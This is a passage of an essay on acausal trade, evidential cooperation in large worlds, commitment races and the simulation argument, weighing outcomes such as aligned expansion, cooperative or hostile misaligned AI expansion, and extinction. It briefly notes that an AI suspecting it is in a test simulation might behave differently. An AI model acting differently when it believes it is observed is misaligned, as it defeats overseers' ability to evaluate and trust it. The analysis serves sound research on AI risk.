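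The rule can also fail to give an answer. If civilization survives, our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinite computations. If everyone in the resulting population would be happy, surviving is infinitely better than extinction, and even a tiny chance of it outweighs every finite consideration. If infinitely many would be happy and infinitely many miserable, raising the chance that they exist adds an endless series of gains and losses whose sum depends on the order in which we add them. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that these problems arise especially in choices about humanity's long-term survival, where the ranking matters most.

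Non-causal decision theory raises the same difficulty without any exotic technology. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of us, and if choosing for ourselves also counts as choosing for them, our choices affect infinitely many places. Suppose aligned expansion is worth 1 in each place, misaligned expansion −0.5 and extinction 0. Making alignment more likely, with the chance of survival fixed, improves things everywhere, so the rule ranks it as better. Making survival more likely, with an even chance of alignment, produces infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so the rule gives no ranking. A stronger version of the rule compares the expected value in each place, which is 0.25 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, so this version ranks survival as better. But in some infinite cases, it also ranks a gamble above an alternative that turns out better whatever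 happens.

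## Can we cooperate with agents we will never meet?

If our choices are linked to those of our exact copies, they may also be linked to those of agents who reason much as we do but want different things. We have nothing to trade with an exact copy, because it already wants what we want. An agent with other values might want something we can make easily, and might be able to make something we want, even if no signal ever passes between us.

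### Trade by prediction

In *acausal trade*, agents who cannot communicate benefit each other by acting on what each infers about the other. Suppose an AI on Earth wants there to be happy minds, and an AI in an unreachable galaxy wants mathematical discoveries, and neither cares where in the universe they occur. If each can predict the other accurately, the AI on Earth can do some mathematics if it predicts that the other will create some happy minds in return. Neither can check what the other does or punish cheating, but an AI that was going to cheat would gain nothing, because its partner would predict this and do nothing for it.

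The difficulty is that each prediction depends on the other. To predict the distant AI, the one on Earth has to predict what the distant AI predicts about Earth, and so on without end. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, points out that agents can avoid this regress by writing proofs about each other instead of running simulations. Let x stand for "we all cooperate" and □x for "x is provable". Suppose the agents' decision rules ensure that they all cooperate if they can prove □x → x, which means "if our cooperation is provable, we cooperate". In symbols, their rules guarantee □(□x → x) → x. A result called Payor's lemma shows that they will then cooperate:

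1. If x is true, then □x → x is true too, because any statement implies a true one.
2. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore extend it to a proof of □x → x, so □x → □(□x → x).
3. Together with the agents' rules, this gives □x → x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the agents' rules, x follows.

This works only if the agents know one another's rules, for example by having each other's source code. Nobody on Earth knows the rules of a distant AI. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI but that humans might manage something simpler.

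### Cooperation through similarity

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the proposal to promote the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote ours. It comes from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which builds on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of *superrationality*. For example, suppose 20 people who think alike each receive a letter. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. Replying "D" always earns you $5 more, whatever the others do. But everyone gets $38 if they all reply "C", and only $5 if they all reply "D". Hofstadter's advice is to reply "C", because people who think like you will probably do whatever you do. When he tried a similar game on friends in 1983, one player decided by tossing a coin, and the puzzle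 writer Martin Gardner chose, with regret, not to cooperate.

Oesterheld applies this to civilizations beyond our reach. A large enough universe contains a vast number of them, and some of their members think about this problem roughly as we do. Agents who make decisions in the same way can have almost any goal, so many of them will have different values from ours. If they care about what happens in places they will never see, we can benefit them by what we do here. Deciding to help them when doing so takes little effort or resources is then evidence that they make the same decision, and that some of them will be helping us. We can't help agents in this way if they care only about their own surroundings.

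Suppose a million scattered civilizations, including ours, want as much happiness as possible in the universe, and another million want as much knowledge as possible. Each civilization can give up 1 unit of the good it values to create 3 units of the other.

| Who helps | Change in total happiness | Change in total knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | +2 million | +2 million |
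| Only the civilizations that want happiness | −1 million | +3 million |
| Only ours | −1 | +3 |

If all the choices are perfectly correlated, the only possible results are the first two rows, and we should help. With partial correlation, we have to consider civilizations that share our values as well as those that don't. Suppose our decision to help raises the chance that every other happiness-seeking civilization helps by 1 percentage point, and the chance that each knowledge-seeking one helps by half a point. We should expect about 10,000 more civilizations to give up a unit of happiness and 5,000 more to create 3 units each, a net gain of about 5,000 units. If the increase for knowledge-seeking civilizations were a fifth of a point instead, we should expect a net loss of about 4,000.

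In general, let s be the rise in the chance that a civilization with our values helps, d the rise for one with other values, and N the number of each. The expected change in happiness is about

3dN − sN − 1.

When N is large, our own sacrifice of 1 unit hardly matters, and helping is worthwhile if d/s is greater than 1/3. Both correlations can be tiny if N is large enough. Oesterheld notes that if helping made each of a billion agents 1% more likely to help, we could expect 10 million more helpers. But a larger N doesn't change the ratio d/s, which acts as a weight, w, on other agents' values. If agents with other values outnumber those with ours, w rises in proportion.

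Agents can have reason to cooperate even when no two of them can help each other. Suppose Ann can help only Bo, Bo can help only Cy, and Cy can help only Ann. If all three reason alike, Ann should help Bo, because her doing so is evidence that Cy will help her. She can't gain by deciding that everyone except her should help. Bo and Cy would have the same reason to exempt themselves, so she should expect them to do so.

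ECL doesn't require us to predict a particular partner, but Treutlein sees no principled line between ECL and acausal trade. To know what our choice implies about an agent who is similar but not identical to us, we have to consider how that agent reasons about agents like us, which brings back the regress.

### Dividing the gains

The example with happiness and knowledge is symmetrical, so the fair bargain is obvious. To study asymmetrical cases, Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem. In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to Alice. If either of them spends y units on Bob's goals, Bob gains √(2y), so the first units help most. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

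The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of both sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here that product is (Alice's utility − 10) × (Bob's utility − 3.16). Under this solution, Alice and Bob each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Treutlein thinks distant agents might converge on this solution because it follows from a few simple principles that economists have already found.

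Everyone has to maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to avoid missing chances to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Otherwise, Alice might be able to give up 1 unit of utility to give Bob 2, while Bob could give up 1 to give Alice 1. If both did so, Alice would lose nothing and Bob would gain 1. But the weights are hard to choose, because utilities have no common scale. Oesterheld considered rescaling them so that each varies by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives a case in which this requires one player to give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. The other player can't give anything back, so the first would be better off refusing.

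The result also depends on what happens if there is no deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they don't cooperate, but if bargaining starts from the threats each could make, one gets 5.5 and the other 2.75. A group may also do better by leaving others out. In a game with three players who would get 3 each on their own, the Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third contributes little. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

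Game theory doesn't determine which of these bargains our choice is evidence for. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a *dependency equilibrium*, in which each player's action is best given what it implies about the others' actions. Any agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off as without cooperation can be such an equilibrium, so many different bargains qualify. The *embedded equilibrium* in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes into account how similar the agents actually are, but nobody knows how similar humans and aliens are.

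The gains also shrink if agents expect most others to share their own values. Treutlein's formulas give these gains for two equally placed groups, as a percentage of what each would achieve alone:

| Share of others expected to have the other group's values | Gain if returns grow with the square root of resources | Gain if returns grow with the logarithm (a billion units each) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
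| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, both the help you expect and the amount worth giving fall as a partner becomes less likely, so the gains soon become negligible. With logarithmic returns, agents with vast resources run out of good uses for them much sooner, and even a fairly unlikely partner is worth helping. Nobody knows which curve better describes what advanced civilizations want.

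### What ECL recommends for AI

Finnveden concludes in *Implications of ECL* that we should give some weight to the values of other humans, aliens and possibly misaligned AIs. Finnveden guesses that our decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share our values as about people who do, but would be surprised if ECL gave a random alien's values more than half the weight of our own. With equal numbers on each side, the one-for-three exchange is worthwhile if w is above 1/3, so it would be worthwhile at 0.5 but not at 0.1.

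Widely held values get more weight. Suppose ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but your choices are half as much evidence about what they do. Finnveden calculates that reducing suffering should then count five times as much as before, relative to creating the future you want. For similar reasons, Oesterheld favours work to prevent futures that almost everyone would hate, and lists premature death, suffering, war and extinction as things that nearly all value systems oppose. People who want to fill space with happiness and people who mainly want to prevent suffering should also do each other favours that require little sacrifice and avoid damaging each other's projects.

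Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, who have written introductions to ECL, want developers to make AI that is cooperative towards other value systems even if its own goals turn out to be wrong. They reason that although we don't know what most distant agents want, those agents would probably prefer an AI that looks for mutually beneficial deals to one that doesn't. Oesterheld similarly suggests giving an AI backup goals that are easy to compromise with, in case the attempt to give it good values fails.

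Finnveden's best guess is that ECL makes work on how AI treats alien civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, depending on how much we would care about aliens without ECL. If ECL led someone to raise the weight they give alien values from 0.05 to 0.25, they would value the work five times as much. Someone who started at 0.5 would have less room to raise it.

The effect on the value of preventing extinction is smaller. Finnveden multiplies the earlier estimate that about a third of our space would stay empty without us by a one in three chance that intelligence wouldn't evolve on Earth again. Preventing extinction would then lose at most about 90% of its value if we cared about alien values as much as our own, and at most half if we gave them a weight of no more than 0.5. Giving weight to the values of misaligned AIs would also make preventing an AI takeover slightly less important, so the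 relative priority of the two risks might hardly change.

### Two kinds of misaligned expansion

ECL gives us a reason to divide misaligned expansion into two outcomes. A *cooperative* misaligned AI makes deals, avoids wars and spends some of its resources on what others value. A *hostile* one makes threats, fights or fills its space with things most others find terrible. We invented the scores below, assuming that nobody else would settle the space. The last two columns show the score by our own values plus w times the score by distant cooperators' values.

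| Outcome | By our values | By distant cooperators' values | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | 100 | 60 | 106 | 130 |
| Cooperative misaligned expansion | 20 | 60 | 26 | 50 |
| Hostile misaligned expansion | 20 | −60 | 14 | −10 |
| Extinction without a successor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hostile misaligned expansion is worse than extinction when w is above 1/3, unless distant agents regard extinction as a loss in itself. In an earlier example, neighbours would settle the space, which made extinction worth 42 by our values. In that case, cooperative misaligned expansion would be better than extinction only if w were above about 0.37.

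Aligned expansion still ranks first, but how good it is by other agents' values depends on what people want the AI to do. Oesterheld imagines a happy, law-abiding alien civilization that enslaves or kills trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Its citizens might consider its AI perfectly aligned, but many distant agents would be appalled. A human civilization that spread factory farming through space might look similar to those agents.

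Nguyen and Aldred warn that work on cooperation might reduce the chance of alignment. Suppose that chance is 50%, and any misaligned AI will be hostile by default. A programme that made every misaligned AI cooperative would justify lowering the chance of alignment by up to 37.5 percentage points if w was 0.5, but by only 7.5 points if w was 0.1. Since no real programme would work every time, it is hard to justify more than a small reduction. Finnveden also finds it very difficult to tell which changes to a misaligned AI would help and which would harm.

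### Does our choice tell us anything about theirs?

Under causal decision theory, w is zero because nothing we do affects the distant agents. Philosophers often test this theory with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes, the choice that follows from causal theory, and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that causal theory gives the right answer in a prisoner's dilemma between similar players who know little about how the other decides. Our relation to aliens is closer to this case than to one between exact copies.

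A causal theorist who expected to be copied tomorrow could commit today to cooperating with the copies, because the commitment would cause them to cooperate too. This doesn't help with civilizations that arose without any influence from us. Riché's wager for people unsure which theory is right would also apply here, with the same problem of comparing stakes between theories.

Even if we accept evidential reasoning, w may be small. Most of the power in the universe may belong to superintelligences, whose minds and circumstances are very unlike ours. We are probably most strongly correlated with beings much like us, who tend to share our values and have less to offer. Nguyen and Aldred say the ratio is highly contested, though Nguyen thinks it is high enough for ECL to matter.

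Language models can respond very differently to the same information about how similar another player is to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 60–80% similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, and some models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

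Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, superintelligences may be willing to cooperate with agents that reason as they do. Even so, people's decisions may not be much evidence about what a superintelligence will do.

A better case for ECL relies on the people who build AI. If we decide to make our AI cooperative, that is evidence that builders on other planets do the same, and their AIs will have the power to help us. The link is then between civilizations facing a similar choice at a similar stage. The argument still fails if builders can't control how their AIs turn out, or if most of them never think about the question.

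Oesterheld thinks that helping would rarely make others less likely to help. If Ann always does the opposite of Bo, and Bo the opposite of Cy, then Ann and Cy always do the same, so the members of a large group can't all do the opposite of one another. It is also hard to see why evolution would produce many agents who reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion.

The gains shrink further because we don't know what others want. In the one-for-three exchange, let h be the chance that our help produces something the other side values, and assume that others are equally likely to succeed with us. Helping is then worthwhile only if 3hw is greater than 1. If w is 0.5, h has to be above two thirds. We might reach that by guessing that most agents want more resources and fewer wars, but probably not by guessing which kind of art they prefer. Nguyen and Aldred expect evolved agents who care about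 distant places to be more likely to value happiness than, say, a particular form of family life, but misaligned AIs could want almost anything.

### Learning too much and committing too soon

Suppose a postal worker tells you, before you reply in Hofstadter's game, that 18 of the other players have defected. Your reply is no longer evidence about what they did, so you may as well defect too. If everyone gets a similar message, everyone defects, although they would have cooperated if they had known less. Similarly, a superintelligence that worked out exactly what distant agents would do could lose its reason to cooperate with them.

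One remedy is *updatelessness*, which means following the policy you would have chosen before you got the information. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, when paying can no longer benefit it. Updateless players would also ignore the postal worker. But we can't assume that distant agents are updateless, and an agent that has already learned too much may see no reason to become updateless.

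Another danger is that agents commit too early. If an agent works out what others have committed to before making its own commitments, it may conclude that it has to give way. To avoid this, it may try to commit before thinking about them at all. If others do the same, they can lock themselves into demands that can't all be met. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as the *commitment races* problem. Agents that never meet can face it too, because in acausal trade each one's commitments can affect what the others infer and therefore do.

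In the earlier example, two AIs both demanded 60% of a region worth 100. Each could expect 25 after a war, compared with 50 from an equal split. If only one made the demand and the other gave way, they would get 60 and 40. Let q be the chance that the other AI makes the same choice as you. Holding back is worth 50q + 40(1 − q), and committing to the 60% demand is worth 25q + 60(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 44%. Finnveden suggests that ECL could therefore discourage premature commitments, and that spreading knowledge of it might help. But careless study of the subject could start the races it is meant to prevent, so Finnveden raises the possibility of keeping early AI systems from thinking about the subject until they and we are more competent.

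Treutlein includes a comment from Max Daniel, who read a draft, in which Daniel links his doubts about ECL's practical implications for humans to how agents' commitments affect one another's expectations. Our choice may be evidence about others only after we have settled which commitments to make, and we have no agreed method for this.

### Acausal normalcy

Critch thinks people pay too much attention to deals with particular partners. Critch's alternative, *acausal normalcy*, is that we should ask which norms a wide range of civilizations would support after reflecting on what other reflective civilizations would support. Proofs like the one above can end without a regress, even though this reasoning may sound circular. Critch compares the process to moral philosophers' search for principles that everybody could accept.

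Critch's main candidate norm is respect for boundaries, which range from cell membranes and people's homes to the borders of civilizations. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and a civilization elsewhere shouldn't fill our region with copies of itself without asking. Under ECL, we would estimate how common different values are and then serve a weighted mixture of them. Critch's approach requires less information, since a norm of consent could suit agents who agree on little else. It is also more familiar, and Critch thinks it supports ordinary human virtues such as honesty and non-violence.

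However, our evidence that boundaries matter to most civilizations comes from only one planet, and the idea may appeal to us mainly because we are separate animals with skins and homes. An AI that can copy itself and merge with others might care less about boundaries. A norm of consent counts against hostile expansion, whatever the AI's other goals, but it gives little guidance on how to use empty space, which makes up most of the difference between aligned and misaligned expansion. Critch strongly suspects that AIs won't discover and follow such norms automatically, and doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

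### Leaving it to wiser agents

Finnveden would leave most questions about what humanity should eventually do to later generations, who will know much more about other value systems and will decide directly how to use space. Oesterheld prefers an AI that can work out ECL for itself to one with a compromise built in, for a similar reason. If the theory is wrong, an AI built to serve alien values would waste resources that could have served ours. An AI that reasons about the question could find the mistake, or discover that there is nobody to cooperate with, and stop compromising.

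Alignment would still matter even if every AI eventually joined the same compromise. Oesterheld points out that the values each AI starts with help determine what the compromise is. If a thousand equally powerful civilizations took part, each would have a thousandth of the influence over all thousand AIs. If our decision to neglect alignment was evidence that others neglected it too, the compromise could serve goals that no civilization wanted.

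Waiting works only if later agents are able and willing to reconsider. Nguyen and Aldred worry that people might build a misaligned AI that never considers ECL, or an obedient one whose owners don't want it to. They also worry that our influence on others might shrink as we learn more. These are reasons to study the subject now and to keep early AI systems from making irreversible commitments, but they don't justify giving an AI a fixed decision theory, because researchers still disagree about which one is right.

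## What changes if our world may be a simulation?

Distant civilizations can't interfere with Earth, but a civilization that was running our world on its computers could alter it or switch it off at any moment. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument uses ordinary beliefs about where computing is heading to give a positive reason to think we might live in a simulation. Most other sceptical ideas of this kind are only hard to disprove, with no such reason to believe them.

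### Counting simulated people

An *ancestor simulation* reproduces a civilization's history, or a variation on it, in enough detail that the people in it are conscious. Bostrom assumes this is possible because a mind depends on the computation a brain carries out, which could run on other hardware. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a planet-sized computer could simulate humanity's entire mental history in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power.

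Suppose a fraction f_P of civilizations at our stage reach technological maturity, a fraction f_I of those run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs K simulations on average. If simulated histories contain as many people as real ones, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

f_sim = f_P·f_I·K / (f_P·f_I·K + 1).

If 1% of civilizations reach maturity, 1% of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million (one second's work for the planet-sized computer), then f_P·f_I·K is 100 and about 99% of people like us are simulated. If each runs only a thousand, the share is 9%. But K could be far above a million, in which case the share is low only if f_P or f_I is close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before maturity, almost no mature civilization runs ancestor simulations, or we almost certainly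 live in a simulation. The last possibility relies on a principle of indifference, under which you are probably simulated if most people with experiences like yours are and nothing you know sets you apart from them.

Bostrom doesn't say which of the three is true. Thomas reads Bostrom as giving the third a probability of about one in three. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* (Harris, 2023) cites about 20% from Bostrom's later work and about 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers. These are mostly estimates of the probability that simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else. If they do, the chance that we are among them is close to 100%.

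The other two possibilities also have implications for our future. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, notes that if civilizations usually die out before they can run simulations, we should take near-term catastrophes more seriously. If mature civilizations refuse to run them, they must control their members very tightly, since even small groups would eventually have the resources to run simulations. AI takeovers alone wouldn't explain why simulations would be rare, because a misaligned AI that replaced its makers could run them too.

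### Does the argument undermine itself?

If we live in a simulation, everything we know about computers comes from inside it. We would have no direct evidence about the civilization outside, including whether it runs many simulations, so the simulation argument seems to undermine the evidence it relies on. Thomas avoids this problem by supposing that we are *not* simulated. Our evidence about technology would then describe the real world, and we could use it to estimate how many simulated people there will be for each unsimulated one.

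Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people like us for each unsimulated one. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations then has a weight of 9, and being unsimulated in a world with them has a weight of 1. Being simulated has a weight of 100, because a world with simulations has 100 simulated people like us for each unsimulated one. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one. Thomas proves that the odds are always at least as high as the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, which here is also ten.

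Much depends on what the 10% refers to. If it is the chance that simulations exist before we consider whether we are in one, it stays at 10% under SSA, and the chance that we are simulated is only 9.9%. Under SIA, the same starting point gives Thomas's odds of ten to one, because a world with simulations has 101 times as many people like us. Thomas can reply that our evidence about technology supports only an estimate conditional on our living in the real world, since otherwise it isn't evidence about that world.

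Thomas takes another objection more seriously. We seem to know that the universe is large, billions of years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would seldom compute all that empty space and time when they could just make the world look that way. So if we do know this, we have strong evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively answers that our evidence may only be that the universe *looks* large and old, which it would whether or not we are simulated.

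Carlsmith thinks the usual version of the simulation argument fails because the simulated people it describes see different things from us. Suppose you wake up with human arms, next to a sign listing nine simulated people, all with tentacles, and one unsimulated human. If the sign is true, you are the human, even though most people are simulated. Our descendants' simulations might be much more accurate, but they would still get details wrong, such as which books are on your shelf. If you are sure that the original history contains your shelf with exactly those books, you know you are not in one of these simulations.

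Carlsmith's version compares whole stories. Suppose you find it plausible that a civilization with your bookshelf will simulate billions of people with other bookshelves. Then it should seem about as plausible that some other civilization has simulated billions of people, including one with your bookshelf. Both stories fit everything you see, so you can't be confident that you are in the original history. This argument seems better, but it gives no definite probability, and Carlsmith remains wary of it because it is unclear which stories are similar enough to deserve similar weight.

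### Could physics rule it out?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues claim that the universe cannot be a simulation. They rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms that can express arithmetic, some truths can't be proved from those axioms. They apply this to a future theory of quantum gravity and conclude that no algorithm could capture every physical truth. As an example, they cite a result that no algorithm can decide, for every system of many particles, whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they infer that any simulation of the universe would leave something out.

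Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a computer can run a process without being able to prove everything about it. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine which squares of a grid are filled at each step. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise, but a computer can always work out the next step. To rule out a simulation, physicists would have to show that the step from one state of nature to the next depends on the answer to an uncomputable question. Faizal and colleagues suggest that non-algorithmic truths might play such a role in quantum collapse, but they don't demonstrate this, so Redden's reply seems right.

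Even that demonstration might not rule out that we live in a simulation. Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that simulators need to reproduce only our observations, not the world behind them. A simulation could show us the results of quantum experiments without computing every particle in the universe. So when physicists showed in 2017 that ordinary computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems, they didn't prove that we live outside a simulation, though some news articles reported that they had. The simulators' own universe might also have different physical laws.

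### Earth's three outcomes inside a simulation

If we live in a simulation, the value of what happens after AGI depends on how long the simulators keep the simulation running. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that they would probably stop it before anyone in it settled space, because simulating a civilization that uses a planet-sized computer would probably require a computer at least that large.

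| What the simulators do | Aligned expansion | Misaligned expansion | Extinction without a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when superintelligence appears | No future in space | No future in space | People die before or around the planned end |
| Study the AI for another century | A good century on Earth | A century that depends on how the AI treats people | No people left, but perhaps another run |
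| Compute the expansion in full | Nearly the value it appears to have | Nearly the value it appears to have | The future is lost, unless they start again |

If we went extinct, simulators might start another run, because simulations would be useful for studying causes. Greene notes that to find out why the First World War began, for example, researchers would have to vary the starting conditions many times and look for trends. If everyone in one run died, they could use the computer for the next. New simulations would then replace some of what we lost, as alien settlers would in the case of the recovered share.

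If we are in a simulation, superintelligence could be why it ends or why it was run. Bostrom wrote that if simulating even one mature civilization takes too many resources, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one. Tomasik adds that simulators would find this period especially interesting because it determines how a civilization uses space. Many simulations might therefore cover our century and end soon afterwards. Simulations meant to show how an AI behaves would have to run a little longer, and an AI that suspected it was in one might behave differently.

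Our lives would still have value if we were in a simulation. Chalmers (2024) argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that the things around us would be real and that we could still live good lives. If simulated people can be happy or suffer, their welfare counts on the total view just as ours does.

### Would running simulations end our own?

Greene worries mainly about simulated people running simulations of their own. If each simulated world can run many more, the computing power they need multiplies until it exceeds what the original computer can provide. The simulators' simplest remedy is to shut down any world that begins simulating others. Changing the world's physics or its inhabitants' minds to prevent this would make it less useful for studying history.

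Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret who writes a program to simulate variations of her own past. The program shuts down any simulation whose Margaret decides to run it. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program in the real world, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to not running it. Suppose the program would create a million simulated Margarets. If Margaret decides to run it, she should expect that the original Margaret, who had the same reasons, ran it too. She is then almost certainly one of the simulated Margarets, so running it is worth almost exactly −1. An evidential decision theorist would therefore not run the program.

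Causal decision theory gives a less definite answer. Running the program is better if Margaret thinks there is less than a 50% chance that doing so would shut her down. But as she becomes more confident that she will run it, she should also become more confident that she is simulated, which makes running it look riskier. If she expects not to run it, running it looks safe again. Some causal theorists conclude that she has no stable choice. Her reasoning also considers only her own survival. On the total view, refusing to run the program wouldn't save a million Margarets, because they would never exist.

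Greene thinks we should be as cautious as Margaret, even though we can't be sure that simulators would shut us down. People wouldn't accept a physics experiment with a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless the benefits were extreme. One objection is that population growth and ordinary computers also make our world harder to simulate. Greene answers that the computing power they require is bounded, while simulations within simulations could multiply without limit. But simulating an expanding civilization could take more computing power than the simulators have, even if that civilization never simulated anyone, so avoiding ancestor simulations wouldn't remove the risk.

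Harris uses the danger to argue that we probably aren't simulated. A mature civilization that can't rule out being in a simulation has a selfish reason not to create one. Even if it could sustain its first simulation, the people inside might run more, and somebody at a lower level might shut everything down to protect themselves. Harris thinks mature civilizations would act on this reason because they have survived long enough to show some caution. Getting everyone to refrain would also be easier than preventing climate change, since each group would benefit from refraining whatever the others did.

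This argument would have to persuade almost everyone. In the example where 1% of civilizations reach maturity and those that run simulations run a million each, simulated people would be a minority only if fewer than one mature civilization in 10,000 ran simulations. The argument also becomes weaker if it succeeds, because a civilization convinced that nobody runs simulations would have less reason to fear running one.

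Greene and Bostrom think that being about to run our own simulations would be strong evidence that we are in one. Thomas disagrees. Suppose the original world ran 100 simulated worlds and each of those ran another 100. Only 101 of the resulting 10,101 worlds would contain simulations. If we found that ours was one of them, the chance that it was the original would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 101. In this example we would still probably be simulated, but the discovery would make that less likely.

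Greene also warns about experiments designed to detect a simulation. In 2012, physicists proposed looking for signs of an underlying grid in the energies of cosmic rays. We would learn little from not finding a grid, since a better simulation might hide it. But finding one could change history enough to make the simulation useless to its makers, who might then stop it. Philosophical discussion of the idea is less dangerous, because people in the original world would discuss it too.

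### How far should the risk of shutdown discount the future?

Saad notes that even a tiny constant chance of shutdown each year makes distant outcomes worth much less in expectation, whether or not we can influence it. But this discount applies only if we are simulated. If p is the probability that we are not, and r is the yearly rate of shutdown if we are, the chance that shutdown hasn't prevented an outcome t years from now is

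p + (1 − p)·e^(−rt).

However large t becomes, this never falls below p. With a 25% chance of being simulated, the distant future keeps at least 75% of its expected value. If we accepted Thomas's ten-to-one odds, it would keep at least 9%. Both reductions are small compared with the astronomical numbers in Bostrom's original calculation, and they shrink the gaps between Earth's three outcomes by the same proportion.

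Shutdown could even be good if the alternative was a future full of suffering. But Saad warns that trying to trigger it too soon could be a grave error, because people could learn more and find a better option if they waited. Saad also considers ways to change the odds without affecting the simulators. If we funded many simulations in which people like us always survived, an evidential decision theorist could treat this as evidence that we live in one. A causal decision theorist would see no point in paying for such evidence. Even for an evidential theorist, our funding would matter little if other civilizations ran most of the simulations and our choice wasn't evidence about theirs.

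### Why a larger future may not count for more

Tomasik's argument is more radical because he counts the effects of what all our simulated copies do. If most of them live in short simulations, helping people and animals now does good in every copy's world, while trying to influence space settlement works only in worlds that last long enough for it to happen. A larger future also has more computing power to simulate its past, so the value of helping now can grow with the size of the future.

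Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average civilization's computers will produce in the far future. Let F be the fraction of N that goes into short simulations of civilizations about to settle space. There are then FN/E simulated planets for every real one. If your choice also decides what all your copies do, near-term help is worth E in the real world and another FN in the simulations.

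Far-future work has value only in the real world. Its value is N·T·D, where T is how much more a unit of future experience matters because of its intensity and how easily it can be changed, and D is how effectively we can influence the future compared with the present. The ratio of far-future to near-term value is therefore

L/S = NTD / (E + FN) = TD / (E/N + F).

If there are no simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows in proportion to N. If F is much larger than E/N, the ratio is about TD/F, and making the future larger barely changes it.

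Tomasik uses 10⁻³⁰ for E/N. He sets T at 10⁴ to allow for the possibility that 0.01% of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours. D is 10⁻³, which combines a factor of ten for our greater uncertainty about whether far-future work does good or harm with a factor of 100 for the chance that later generations or AIs undo it. He assumes that one part in 10,000 of future experience takes place in ancestor simulations and that 1% of those cover the period before expansion, so F is 10⁻⁶. With these values, there are 10²⁴ simulated Earths for each real one.

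| Assumptions (D = 10⁻³, E/N = 10⁻³⁰) | Value of far-future work relative to near-term help |
|---|---|
| T = 10⁴, no simulations | 10³¹ |
| T = 10⁴, F = 10⁻⁶ | 10 million |
| T = 1, F = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| T = 1, F = 10⁻² | 0.1 |

On Tomasik's estimates, far-future work is still ten million times as valuable as near-term help, but its advantage has fallen by a factor of 10²⁴. If the future were a billion times larger, the ratio in the first row would rise to 10⁴⁰ and the others wouldn't change. In the last row, near-term help is ten times as valuable as far-future work. Tomasik doesn't claim to know the inputs accurately, and he leaves open which kind of work is better.

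### What the cancellation depends on

The strongest assumption is that our choice counts for all our copies. Suppose there is a 25% chance that F is 10⁻⁶ and a 75% chance that there are no simulations. A causal decision theorist who uses SSA still assigns a 75% chance to there being no simulations, so far-future work is about 7.5 × 10³⁰ times as valuable as near-term help. Someone who counts all the copies gets a ratio of only 40 million, because near-term help does so much good in the 25% case. The rule for counting copies therefore matters much more than the usual disagreements about whether the simulation argument works.

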